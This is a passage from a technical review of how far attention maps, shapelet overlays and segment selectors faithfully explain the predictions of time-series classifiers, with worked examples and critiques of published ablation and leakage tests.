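Nine of the 13 methods in Le and colleagues' comparison, including ShapeFormer, classify all 40 BasicMotions test recordings correctly. Two others misclassify one recording each, and another misclassifies two. Only the nearest-neighbour classifier with Euclidean distance does much worse, at 67.6% accuracy.

The nine successful methods have little in common. MiniRocket summarises the recording with a large set of convolutional filters, WEASEL+MUSE counts short patterns after converting them into symbols, and LCEM combines many decision trees. ShapeFormer's convolutional branch might also be able to distinguish the four activities on its own. The shapelet branch would then be largely unnecessary, but the overlay would look equally convincing.

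A classifier can do well on some time-series datasets without using the order of the time steps. *Back to Basics* (Dhariyal, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023) compared tabular methods such as random forests, which treat each step as an unrelated column in a table, with three leading time-series classifiers, including MiniRocket. The tabular methods did better on about 28% of 25 multivariate datasets. Order matters in many of the others, since the best tabular method averaged 61% accuracy and the best time-series method averaged 71%.

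Several other networks also have a published figure for BasicMotions, and the figures highlight different things:

- SVP-T's shows one random badminton recording from the test set. Most of the segments with high attention come from the three rotation variables. An acceleration segment, S4, is an exception, and Zuo and colleagues trace its high attention to another segment, S38, that overlaps it in time.
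- *A Shapelet-based Framework for Unsupervised Multivariate Time Series Representation Learning* (2023) represents each recording by its match to just two shapelets, both of which cover all six variables.
- *Causal and Local Correlations Based Network for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2024) uses Grad-CAM, a post hoc method that relies on gradients, and draws rectangles around the features that it considers distinctive.

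These figures may be consistent with one another, because each concerns a different network and the data contain enough information to classify the recordings in several ways. But a reader cannot combine them to find out which sensor matters for recognising badminton.

A pattern in an attention figure can also come partly from the network's design. SVP-T is built to strengthen the attention between overlapping segments from different variables. With its default settings, an overlap of 20 steps in BasicMotions raises the multiplier for a pair from 1.5 to 1.83. Zuo and colleagues present the overlap between S4 and S38 as an illustration that this mechanism works, but the mechanism is likely to make the network favour overlapping pairs whether or not they help it classify. Their report that the mechanism gives higher accuracy than ordinary self-attention is better evidence.

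### Measurements that would test reliance

For ShapeFormer, the simplest useful addition would be the contribution of each branch. Because the final layer is linear, each class score is exactly the sum of a term from the shapelet branch, a term from the convolutional branch and a constant. Suppose the terms for one recording are as follows, with constants of zero:

| | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|
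| Shapelet branch | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Convolutional branch | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Class score | 2.4 | 0.9 |

The network labels this recording "walking", but the shapelet branch favours running, so an overlay of three well-fitting walking shapelets would explain that label poorly. Anyone with the trained model could print these terms beneath the figure with very little effort.

Even if the shapelet branch's contribution were close to zero for every class in this recording, the branch might still matter for other recordings. A direct check would be to replace the shapelet branch's output with its average over the training set, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many of the 40 predicted test labels change. Doing the same with the convolutional branch would show whether the shapelets can support the decisions without it.

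For the shapelet branch, the figure should show the first row of the attention matrix instead of the full map. That row contains only weights, so the figure should also show how the walking score changes when one shapelet's token is removed and the network recomputes the rest. Each bar would show one shapelet's effect on the score, and a negative bar would mean that the shapelet lowers the walking score.

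None of these measurements changes the recording, so they cannot establish that the label depends on a particular stretch of it. To test that, a researcher could replace a best-fit subsequence with a straight line between its endpoints, as *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does to measure the importance of segments. The researcher would then have to rerun the whole network, including the search for matches and the convolutional branch. Because the search may find the next stride instead, testing whether the label depends on the stride pattern would also require replacing every close match.

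A fall in the walking score would also need a comparison, because any alteration might disturb the network. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. It keeps a trained classifier fixed, replaces its internal descriptions of the highest-ranked patches first, and records how quickly accuracy falls. It then repeats the test with the patches in random order and in reverse order. For ShapeFormer, the equivalent controls would be random segments of the same length in the same variables, and the best-fit subsequences of the lowest-ranked shapelets. If replacing the top three walking matches lowered the walking score no more than replacing random segments did, the overlay would have highlighted segments that matter no more to the network than random ones. A larger fall across the ten walking recordings in the test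 set, and in several separately trained networks, would be evidence that ShapeFormer relies on the top matches.

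## Do attention weights track what drives the prediction?

Even the attention weights that can reach ShapeFormer's output may have little effect on the predicted label. The direct way to test this is to change the weights, remove them, or replace them with a fixed pattern, and see how the output changes. Researchers first did this with language models, whose attention maps highlight words instead of time steps.

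### The dispute over language models

A network that classifies film reviews might put most of its attention on the word "brilliant" and label the review positive. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether very different attention could have led to the same output. They changed only the attention weights in trained networks, keeping the word vectors and the final layer fixed. First they shuffled the weights at random. Then, for each text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than a small amount ε. For many texts they found very different weights within this limit, and they argued that these were equally plausible explanations of the same output.

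A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three parts of the input have the values 1, 0 and 0.5, and the output is their weighted sum:

- **Weights (0.5, 0.5, 0):** 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5
- **Weights (0, 0, 1):** 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Two attention maps can highlight different parts of a series and still produce the same output. Here, one map highlights the parts with values 1 and 0, and the other highlights only the third part, which has value 0.5. Because the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ sum to 1, the output equals 0.5 + 0.5(a₁ − a₂), so it is 0.5 whenever a₁ = a₂.

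Longer inputs leave more ways to change the attention weights without changing the prediction. With one weight per time step, a BasicMotions recording has 100 weights, which can vary in 99 independent ways because they must sum to 1. If a linear classifier takes the weighted average as input, keeping the probabilities of the four activities fixed imposes only three conditions, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. That leaves at least 96 independent ways to shift the weights.

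The original map can still be correct even though other weights give the same output. The two sets of weights in the example describe different calculations, which can give different outputs when the input changes. If the value 0.5 rises to 0.9 and the weights stay the same, the output remains 0.5 with (0.5, 0.5, 0) but becomes 0.9 with (0, 0, 1). Jain and Wallace's search is therefore evidence against treating an attention map as the only possible account of an output, but it does not show that the network's output is independent of its weights.

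Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them. In a working network, the same parameters have to produce the weights for every input. For example, one network might give much more weight to values far from 0.5, and another to values near 0.5. For the values 1, 0 and 0.5, their weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and both output a weighted average of 0.5. For the values 1, 0.2 and 0.5, the first outputs about 1, while the second still outputs 0.5. A search that treats each input separately doesn't test whether one set of parameters can match the original network's outputs on every input.

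Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to match the first network's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This tests whether any network that makes these predictions must have similar attention, which is a stricter test than finding alternative weights for one text. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), the debate also produced evidence that attention weights can be robust explanations in some cases. The answer seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention for question answering and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks may allow fewer alternatives, but a failed search doesn't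 prove that none exist.

Serrano and Smith, also in 2019, tested whether the largest weights mark the words that the decision depends on, which is a sense of "explanation" closer to faithfulness. They removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the decision flipped. Combining each weight with its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the weight changes, identified the important words better than the weight alone. This fits the earlier distinction between weight and contribution, because in a linear classifier the gradient of a class score with respect to a weight is the class evidence that the weight multiplies.

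### Replacing learned attention with a fixed pattern

With time series, Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, went further and replaced the attention matrix altogether. One of their networks was PatchTST in its original role as a forecaster, which predicts the next values of a series from patches of past values. They trained versions in which each token draws only on itself (the identity matrix), versions in which it draws equally on all tokens, and versions in which attention contributes nothing. They did the same with other networks, including Timer, a large pre-trained forecaster. The table shows mean squared errors, so lower is better:

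| Network and dataset | Learned attention | Identity | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, ETTh1 (electrical transformer) | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.392 |
| PatchTST, Weather | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.154 |
| Timer, ECL (electricity use) | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.135 |
| Timer, Traffic | 0.350 | 0.397 | 0.358 |

When forecasting 96 steps ahead, PatchTST was at least as accurate with the identity as with learned attention on all five datasets. For Timer, by contrast, the identity raised the error by 17% on ECL and 13% on Traffic, so the model did rely on sharing information between tokens. But a plain average raised Timer's error by only about 2%, which suggests that the exact proportions of the mixture, which an attention map displays, mattered little.

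These results show that PatchTST does not need learned attention to forecast well, but not that a PatchTST trained with attention ignores it, since training without attention produces a different network. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that, over eight datasets, training PatchTST without attention raised the average error by 2.0%, while removing attention from an already trained PatchTST raised it by 14.4%. A network can therefore rely on its attention even if one trained without it would forecast almost as well.

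Liang and colleagues also altered trained networks, and found that adding noise to PatchTST's attention or blending it with a plain average had little effect. The apparent conflict with the 14.4% may be due to the different interventions. A plain average still passes a mixture of the tokens to the later layers, whereas Kim and Kim set the output of the attention modules to zero. The later layers were not trained on such input, which may account for some of the added error.

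Liang and colleagues tested PatchTST on a synthetic series for which they knew where attention should go. The series was a smooth wave with triangular bumps, and the height of each bump depended on the height of the one before, so forecasting the next bump requires information from the most recent one. PatchTST's attention was nearly the same for patches with and without bumps, and its forecasts of the next bump were often wrong. These poor forecasts make the result a weak argument against attention maps in general, because a network that had not learned the rule would be expected to produce a nearly even map.

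### Comparing attention with a forecast peak

Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, tested whether the hour with the highest attention weight is the hour in which a network forecasts peak electricity demand. Their network forecasts Panama's demand for the next 24 hours. It condenses the past week's demand into one vector and uses it as the query for 24 tokens, each containing the weather and calendar information for one of the coming hours.

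| Over 31 days | Median distance from actual peak | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the forecast | 0 hours | 51.6% |
| Peak one week earlier | 0 hours | 51.6% |
| Hour with the highest attention | 5 hours | 0% |

The hour with the highest weight can be unstable if the weights are nearly equal, so Akamatsu and Yamanaka also added up the weights within an hour of each peak. Compared with an even spread of weights, the total was 1.16 times as large around the actual peak, 1.11 times around the forecast peak, and 1.14 times around the peak from the week before, a control for the weekly rhythm of demand. The attention was no more concentrated on the network's forecast peak than on one copied from last week's data.

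Retraining changed how far the attention peak was from the actual peak. On the 30 days common to three training runs, the median distance was 4.5 hours in one run, 6 in another and 1 in the third. In all three runs, the forecast's peak was closer to the actual peak than the attention peak was on most days.

These results show that the darkest hour on the attention map can't be read as the forecast peak, but the weights could still be faithful. If people turn up their air conditioning in the afternoon after a hot morning, a good forecast of an afternoon peak depends on the morning's temperature, so a high weight on the morning would be correct. The network also uses a single set of weights for all 24 hourly forecasts, so there is little reason to expect those weights to single out one hour.

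### Removing the largest weights

The most favourable result comes from *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026), a network that predicts the next measurements in patients' records, where heart rate may appear every few minutes and lactate only every few hours. For each variable, CVTA stores the latest value, its recent rate of change and the time since the last measurement. A single attention layer combines this information across variables, and the network adds the output to each variable's latest value to get the prediction.

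To test the weights, Joshi and Hauskrecht set the three largest to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and measured the change in squared error. They did the same with the three smallest. On Physionet, an intensive care dataset with 37 variables, removing the top three raised the error by 0.0417, from a normal level of about 0.0023. Removing the bottom three lowered it by about 0.00001. The effect of removing the top three varied widely between the variables CVTA predicted. The error for oxygen saturation rose to about 130 times its normal level, while the error for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, rose by only 19%.

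Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. The experiment shows that CVTA's predictions depend heavily on the mixture, but comparing the largest weights with the smallest is an easy test to pass. Suppose three variables have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Removing the smallest and rescaling leaves 0.91 and 0.09, which is almost the same mixture. Removing the largest leaves 0.90 and 0.10 on two variables that previously had almost no influence. The second change will usually matter more, even if some other ranking would identify the important variables better. A harder test would compare removal by weight with removal by weight and gradient combined, as Serrano and Smith did. The network was also not trained on such altered mixtures, which may account for part of the large increase.

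In CVTA's equations, the attention weights depend only on which variables staff have measured and how long ago, not on the measured values. This limits what the map can show about an individual patient. Joshi and Hauskrecht discuss a patient with very high lactate, for whom the largest weight, 0.22, is on bicarbonate. They link bicarbonate to lactate through the body's acid-base balance, which is medically sensible. However, a patient with normal lactate and the same measurement times would have exactly the same weights. The map may correctly show that CVTA uses bicarbonate to predict lactate, but it cannot show a response to this patient's condition.

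### Tests on classifiers

PatchTST, Timer, the Panama network and CVTA all predict values, so the results may not carry over to classifiers. A forecast can often follow recent values closely, while a label such as "badminton" may depend on one brief swing. Liang and colleagues leave time-series classification for further study.

One experiment used an image classifier with an architecture similar to PatchTST's. Replacing its learned attention with a plain average in all eight layers, without retraining, reduced its accuracy from 89.8% to 33.4%. Replacing it in only the first four layers reduced accuracy to 82.1%, and replacing it in only the last four reduced accuracy to 44.2%. Learned attention mattered mostly in the later layers of this network, so a map of the first layer would have shown weights from the half where attention mattered less.

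The evidence from time-series classifiers is mixed. LAXCAT lost accuracy when a plain average replaced its learned attention weights, but MILLET did about as well without attention. Neither result shows whether the weights for a particular recording track what drove its prediction.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of a transformer as it classified individual recordings. They used the JapaneseVowels dataset, where the model receives 12 audio variables over 25 time steps and must identify which of nine people spoke the vowel. Their transformer has three attention layers with eight heads each and classifies 97.6% of the test recordings correctly.

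Their method, activation patching, copies internal values from one run of a network into another:

1. Run the network on a recording that it classifies correctly and save the output of each attention head.
2. Run it on a recording of the same speaker that it misclassifies, but replace the output of one head with the saved version.
3. Measure how much the probability of the correct speaker rises.

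In the main example, the network gave the correct speaker a probability of only 0.11. Replacing the outputs of all eight heads in the first layer raised it by 0.89, to almost 1, and replacing only head 6 raised it by 0.68. In a second pair of recordings, from another speaker, replacing the whole first layer's outputs raised the probability by 0.67, but replacing only head 6 raised it by just 0.15. Head 3 had the largest effect of any single head, 0.19. So a head that appears crucial in one case study may matter much less in another.

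In the main example, the separate effects of the eight heads add up to 3.4, although the probability could rise by at most 0.89. Evidently, several heads could each repair much of the same error alone. In the second pair, the separate effects add up to 0.59, slightly less than the effect of the whole layer, so the heads overlapped less or had to work together.

This overlap matters for tests that remove one head at a time. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount that Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 heads of the language model BERT individually and found that most contributed very little. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has almost no effect, but removing both may have a large one. The direction of patching matters for a similar reason. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024),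 copying values from a successful run into a failing one tests whether a component is sufficient, and copying them the other way tests whether it is necessary. Kalnāre and colleagues copied only from successful runs, so they showed that head 6 was enough to correct one error, but the network may not need it for recordings it already classifies correctly.

Kalnāre and colleagues also plotted head 6's attention weights, which were highest at a few time steps, mostly near the end. When they replaced the head's output at one step at a time, the largest effects came at steps 1, 16, 21 and 23, counting from 0. They compared the two patterns only by eye, and the patterns measure different things. The attention plot shows how much all the tokens draw on each step. Patching step 16 replaces the new vector of token 16, which may contain information from any of the 25 steps. The experiment is good evidence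 that some heads affect the label, but it does not test whether the weights identify the steps that matter.

### Why the results differ

Attention matters more when information has no other way to reach the output. In PatchTST, each layer adds its input back to its output, and the final layer takes every token as direct input, so each token's own information can reach the output even if attention contributes nothing. CATS, another forecaster, starts from tokens that contain no information about the input series, so that information can enter them only through attention.

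Kim and Kim removed attention from trained networks and compared the rise in error with the rise from removing the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. On average, removing attention raised the error 0.45 times as much as removing the feed-forward layers in PatchTST, 1.32 times as much in iTransformer and 21.9 times as much in CATS. In iTransformer, each token stands for a whole variable, and only attention combines variables.

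ShapeFormer's shapelet branch lies between these cases. Information from 39 of the 40 shapelets can reach the branch's output only through attention, but the class token keeps the information from its own shapelet. The convolutional branch bypasses this attention.

Measuring how much attention weights contribute to a prediction requires a comparison that changes only the weights. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the course of simulated reactor accidents. Its last stage uses attention to pool the vectors of all recent time steps. When they used only the latest step's vector instead, the median R² (a measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect prediction) fell from 0.919 to 0.461. Pooling was clearly useful, but the change removed direct access to the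 earlier vectors along with the weights. Comparing attention pooling with a plain average of the same vectors would have shown how much the weights themselves contributed.

Even when the input can affect the prediction only through attention, the weights can be hard to interpret if earlier layers have mixed the input. Suppose an earlier layer replaces each of the values 1, 0 and 0.5 with 20% of itself plus 80% of their average, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. Moving all the weight from the highest value to the lowest now changes the output by 0.2 instead of 1. The weights look as selective as before, but each one now applies to a similar mixture of the whole input.

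Most of the networks in the 2019 dispute were recurrent. Such networks read a text word by word and carry information forward, so each word's vector also reflects its neighbours. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) identifies the lack of a training goal for individual words as the likely reason attention was unfaithful in these networks. Adding such a goal, for example filling in hidden words, ties each vector more closely to its own word. Changes to the attention weights then affected the output more, and accuracy did not fall.

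The same problem arises with time series. In Kalnāre and colleagues' classifier, three convolutional layers come before the first attention layer, so each token already combines information from up to nine of the 25 time steps. CVTA computes each variable's vector from that variable alone and has only one attention layer, so its weights apply to separate variables. This may be one reason its test turned out well.

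The results also depend on what the researchers changed. Changing the weights while keeping the vectors fixed tests the weights alone. Patching a head's output changes the weights and the vectors together. Changing the input, for example by deleting part of a recording, makes the network recompute everything, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. When Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather data with average values, the attention map became almost uniform. This shows that the attention depends on the weather data, but it doesn't establish that the attention affects the forecast.

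A direct test for ShapeFormer would take a walking recording and replace the class token's attention weights with equal ones, or with its weights from a running recording, while keeping the trained network and all the walking recording's vectors unchanged. If the class scores barely changed, the original weights could not explain why the network chose "walking", even if they were highest for the walking shapelets.

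## Are the few shapelets in a figure enough to produce the prediction?

A shapelet figure usually shows far fewer patterns than the classifier uses. Wen and colleagues display two, three or five shapelets at a time, but their Shapelet Bottleneck Model (SBM) uses 360 for BasicMotions. Even if the displayed shapelets have the largest weights, the hundreds of others may together outweigh them. A simple test is to discard the shapelets outside the figure and see whether the classifier still works.

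Lee and colleagues ran this test on Learning Time-series Shapelets (LTS), ShapeNet and the SBM. They ranked each model's shapelets by the absolute size of their weights in the linear classifier, then restricted the model to the top one, two or three. They also measured coverage, the share of time steps that lie under at least one shapelet at its best fit. These are the averages over the 30 UEA datasets:

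| Model | Accuracy, top 1 | Accuracy, top 3 | Accuracy, all | Coverage, top 3 | Coverage, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | 23.5% | 25.0% | 71.5% | 68% | 98% |
| ShapeNet | 30.7% | 32.5% | 63.1% | 55% | 73% |
| SBM | 25.2% | 29.2% | 72.8% | 73% | 98% |

Guessing at random among each dataset's classes would average about 22%, so LTS with three shapelets barely beats guessing. The three shapelets also overlap, with 42% of the time steps falling within more than one of them for LTS, 24% for ShapeNet and 49% for the SBM.

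Lee and colleagues conclude that these methods need the entire set of shapelets to recover their accuracy, and that the set covers too much of the series to give a focused explanation. The first conclusion goes too far, because they tested nothing between three shapelets and all of them. Ten or thirty might be enough. The coverage of the full sets is also hard to interpret, because it counts every shapelet's best fit, even if the match is poor or the weight is close to zero. A model could therefore have 98% coverage and still rely on a small part of the recording.

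### Why refitting matters

Lee and colleagues do not say whether they refitted the linear classifier after removing the other shapelets. The results suggest they did not. A refitted classifier should rarely get worse when given another shapelet, but ShapeNet's accuracy fell from 30.7% with one shapelet to 28.7% with two, and LTS's accuracy on the 128 single-variable UCR datasets fell from 41.6% with one to 40.3% with three.

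Without refitting, accuracy can collapse even if the remaining shapelet separates the classes perfectly. Suppose a classifier adds up four distances and outputs "badminton" if

3 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃ − d₄

is positive, and "walking" otherwise. In badminton recordings all four distances are 0.5, and in walking recordings they are all 1:

| Distances used | Badminton score | Walking score | Correct labels |
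|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | −1 | Both |
| Only d₁ | 2.5 | 2 | Badminton only |
| d₁, with the others set to their average of 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Both |

Dropping a distance from the sum is the same as setting it to zero, which means a perfect match. In the second row, the classifier therefore treats every recording as a perfect match for three shapelets. LTS and ShapeNet both use distances, so this may explain part of their collapse. The SBM uses presence scores, where zero means the pattern is absent, so removing a shapelet is a more natural change. It still takes away all the evidence that the shapelet usually supplies.

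If Lee and colleagues kept the old weights, the drop shows that the top three terms of the sum rarely produce the right label by themselves, but the three patterns may still contain enough information to classify the recordings. Refitting the weights would test this, but it would create a new classifier. Setting the missing distances to their averages, as in the last row, would keep the original classifier and avoid the artificial perfect matches.

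The ranking may also make the figures look worse than they are, because it uses only the weights and ignores how well each shapelet fits the recording. When Wen and colleagues explain a single decision, they choose the shapelets with the largest product of weight and presence score, so a figure of a running recording can show different shapelets from a figure of a walking recording. Lee and colleagues did not test figures of this kind.

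With the SBM, we can check whether the displayed shapelets are enough to determine a particular label. In the earlier heartbeat example, three shapelets gave ischaemia a score of 2.02 and normal a score of −1.64, a lead of 3.66. With the default settings, the model would have 57 other shapelets for this single-variable dataset. A presence score cannot exceed 1, so each of these shapelets can change the lead by at most the difference between its two weights. If that difference were 0.05 for every shapelet, they could change the lead by at most 57 × 0.05 = 2.85, so the three displayed shapelets would guarantee "ischaemia". If it were 0.1, they could change the lead by as much as 5.7, so the label might depend on patterns outside the figure. Anyone with the trained model could print this limit below the overlay.

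### What smallest distances leave out

Sometimes no number of short shapelets is enough. Lee and colleagues generated two synthetic datasets in which every series has two peaks, each 11 steps long, at random positions in background noise. In the order dataset, one class has an upward peak followed by a downward one, and the other class has them in reverse. In the distance dataset, the peaks are 20 steps apart in one class and 50 in the other. Lee and colleagues set the length of all shapelets to 11 steps:

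| Dataset | LTS | ShapeNet | ShapeConv | SBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 52.2% | 52.5% | 53.4% | 52.8% |
| Distance | 53.1% | 50.7% | 49.8% | 55.2% |

All four models do little better than a coin toss. This follows from the definition of the smallest distance. Take two short series without noise:

X = (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0)

Y = (0, 0, −2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0)

The series X and Y each contain six segments of three steps. X starts with (0, 0, 2), (0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0), followed by the same three with the sign reversed. Y contains the same six segments, but the negative ones come first. The smallest distance from a shapelet to a series depends only on which segments the series contains, so any shapelet of three steps has the same smallest distance to X as to Y. Even a deep network could not distinguish X from Y if it received only these distances, because its input would be identical for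 both.

A shapelet that spans both peaks solves the problem. The shapelet (2, 0, 0, −2) has a distance of 0 from X and 3.46 from Y. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the four models can reach perfect accuracy on both datasets with longer shapelets, but they object that a long shapelet no longer shows which regions matter. In the distance dataset, a shapelet that covers both of the closer peaks needs at least 31 steps, and the peaks fill only 22 of them, so the coloured band also includes the noise between the peaks.

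This objection is stronger for the order dataset than for the distance dataset. In the distance dataset, the length of the gap separates the classes, so a band that includes the gap is a reasonable explanation. The near-random results also depend on the fixed shapelet length of 11 steps, while the SBM normally also learns much longer shapelets. Another solution is to give the classifier the position of each best match, as aeon's random dilated shapelet transform does.

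### Classifying only what the figure shows

Lee and colleagues' own classifier, INSHAPE, has no fixed set of shapelets. It selects segments from each new recording and hides the rest before computing the label:

1. A change-point algorithm called PELT cuts the series into segments of different lengths. Each segment has a cost, which is lower if its values are alike, and each cut adds a penalty β. PELT finds the cuts with the lowest total.
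2. A small transformer, the selector, computes a probability of keeping each segment. During training, a random draw with this probability switches the segment on or off.
3. The program sets every value in the switched-off segments to zero and leaves the other segments in place.
4. A second network, the predictor, computes the label from the result. By default, this is an InceptionTime network.

Suppose PELT segments the series (0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0), with the squared deviations from each segment's mean as the cost. Without cuts, the cost is 16.9. Cutting before and after the 3s reduces it to zero but adds a penalty of 2β, so PELT makes both cuts if β is below about 8.4.

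Training adjusts the selector and the predictor together to minimise the prediction error plus λ times the number of time steps kept. A larger λ favours shorter explanations. The kept segments stay in place, so the predictor can use their order and the distance between them. Lee and colleagues report that INSHAPE outperforms the other models on both synthetic datasets.

On the UEA datasets, INSHAPE's average accuracy is 74.3%, and it keeps 55% of each series. The design prevents the kept segments from overlapping, but that is not evidence that they are the right ones. INSHAPE ranks only slightly ahead of the SBM on average (2.55 against 2.57) and is less accurate than the SBM on 14 of the 30 datasets. Lee and colleagues reran the competing methods and obtained 66.6% for ShapeConv, but Wen and colleagues list 74.3% for it, the same as INSHAPE. INSHAPE's advantage is clearer on the UCR datasets,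 where its accuracy is 84.1%, compared with 74.8% for ShapeConv and 73.8% for the SBM.

Keeping 55% of a series still leaves the reader more than half of it to examine. Lee and colleagues report an average of 1.5 segments for the UEA datasets. This must be the number per variable, because one or two segments in total could not cover half of every variable. At that rate, a figure of a six-variable recording would contain about nine coloured segments. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of cutting the series but did not compare the trained selector with one that keeps segments at random, which might do nearly as well.

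It is also unclear how much the restriction lowers accuracy. *Learning Soft Sparse Shapes for Efficient Time-Series Classification* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.8% for InceptionTime with the whole series as input on the same 128 UCR datasets, 7.7 percentage points more than INSHAPE. But it also reports 93.3% for its own model, SoftShape, whereas Lee and colleagues obtained 84.0% when they reran SoftShape. The two groups evidently trained or tested their models differently, and this alone could account for the gap between InceptionTime and INSHAPE.

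### When the selection gives away the answer

INSHAPE's predictor receives only the selected segments, but its selector processes every segment, so the choice of which to keep can give the predictor information about the hidden ones. Lee and colleagues' statement that "the classification depends exclusively on the selected segments" is therefore true of the predictor but not of the whole classifier.

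Suppose recordings of badminton and standing differ only in steps 41 to 60. Badminton has a burst there, and standing has a flat stretch at a value of 1. The two activities are equally common. Two selectors would allow perfect accuracy:

| | Badminton | Standing | Average steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector 1 | Keeps the burst | Keeps nothing | 10 |
| Selector 2 | Keeps nothing | Keeps the flat stretch | 10 |

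With selector 2, the predictor outputs "badminton" whenever its input is blank. Both selectors give the same prediction error and penalty, so training does not favour the first. But with selector 2, a figure of a badminton recording would have no coloured segment, even though the label depends on the burst.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, study methods that train a selector and a predictor together, including INVASE, whose training objective has the same form as INSHAPE's. They prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such an objective keeps at most one feature per input. The selector determines the class and encodes it in its choice of feature. With ten classes, it could keep feature 1 for the first class, feature 2 for the second, and so on, regardless of the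 features' values.

In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, a method called L2X kept a single pixel of each image, and its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel cannot normally distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from the L2X selector's choice of pixel.

INSHAPE's selector scores each segment without information about the others, so it cannot classify the whole recording and then mark the answer somewhere else. The high coverage also suggests that INSHAPE is far from the extreme solution in the proof, which would keep almost nothing. But a selector that scores segments separately can still reveal what a hidden segment contains, as selector 2 does.

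In Lee and colleagues' results, the selector probably conveyed the class of some series by hiding them entirely. When they replaced InceptionTime with another predictor, ModernTCN, INSHAPE kept an average of 0.71 segments per series on ItalyPowerDemand, a dataset with two classes. A series with anything left has at least one segment, so at least 29% of the series must have been blank. Accuracy was 94.1%, so at most 6% of the series got the wrong label, and at least 23% were blank but got the right one. All blank inputs are identical, so the predictor gives them the same label, and only the selector's decision to hide everything can have separated them from the other class.

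A blank input may mean something sensible, such as "none of the other class's patterns is present", and the SBM uses absence in a similar way. But a blank figure does not show which patterns the selector searched for and did not find. With InceptionTime, the default predictor, the selector kept an average of 1.14 segments per series on this dataset, so the same calculation does not establish that any inputs were blank there.

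Jethani and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a measurement sometimes only determines which others are relevant. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If a patient with chest pain has a high level, heart imaging helps to predict survival, and if the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the appropriate image, then leave troponin out of the explanation. In three synthetic datasets with a feature of this kind, INVASE kept that feature in only 38% to 47% of cases, although it mattered in all of them. INSHAPE avoids this particular omission because its selector cannot use one segment to decide whether to keep another.

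### Checking for a leak

To detect such signals, Jethani and colleagues developed a test called EVAL-X. They hide a random half of the features in each training example and train a new network, the evaluator, to predict the label from the rest. Since these random choices have nothing to do with the label, the evaluator cannot learn to read the class from the pattern of hidden features. They then give it the features that the selector kept. If its accuracy is much lower than the original predictor's, the selection itself probably carried information:

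| Method, on handwritten digits | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections, so the selector can't improve the prediction by encoding the class in its choice of inputs. Two radiologists ranked explanations from REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and a fourth method for 50 chest X-rays, and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best.

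Lee and colleagues do not report a test of this kind for INSHAPE. They did replace each selected segment with the nearest of a set of typical patterns, keeping everything else hidden. Average accuracy over 18 UCR datasets was 81.5%, compared with 86.8% for the original segments, and they interpret this as evidence that the typical patterns are faithful. But the same parts of the series stay hidden after the replacement, so if the choice of segments itself signals the class, that signal remains. Training a new classifier on the selected segments has the same weakness, because the new classifier can learn to use that signal too.

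A more direct check would be to set every kept value to 1 and every hidden value to 0, then train a classifier on the result. If it identified the classes well, the choice of which values to keep would reveal much about the class. This would not prove that INSHAPE's predictor uses that information, since the position of a segment can be legitimate evidence, as in the order dataset. Running EVAL-X with random segments hidden would help to distinguish such evidence from class information encoded in the selection. The evaluator could still use the shapes and positions of the kept segments, but it could not infer the class from a blank input.

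Passing EVAL-X does not rule out a leak, however. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call an explanation "encoding" if it scores better than its displayed values should allow. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that such explanations can pass EVAL-X. In one experiment with film reviews, the "explanation" was ten words chosen because they usually occur with the label the model had predicted. The evaluator was 83.7% accurate, which was high enough for the leak to go undetected. The selection used no information about the model except its predicted labels.

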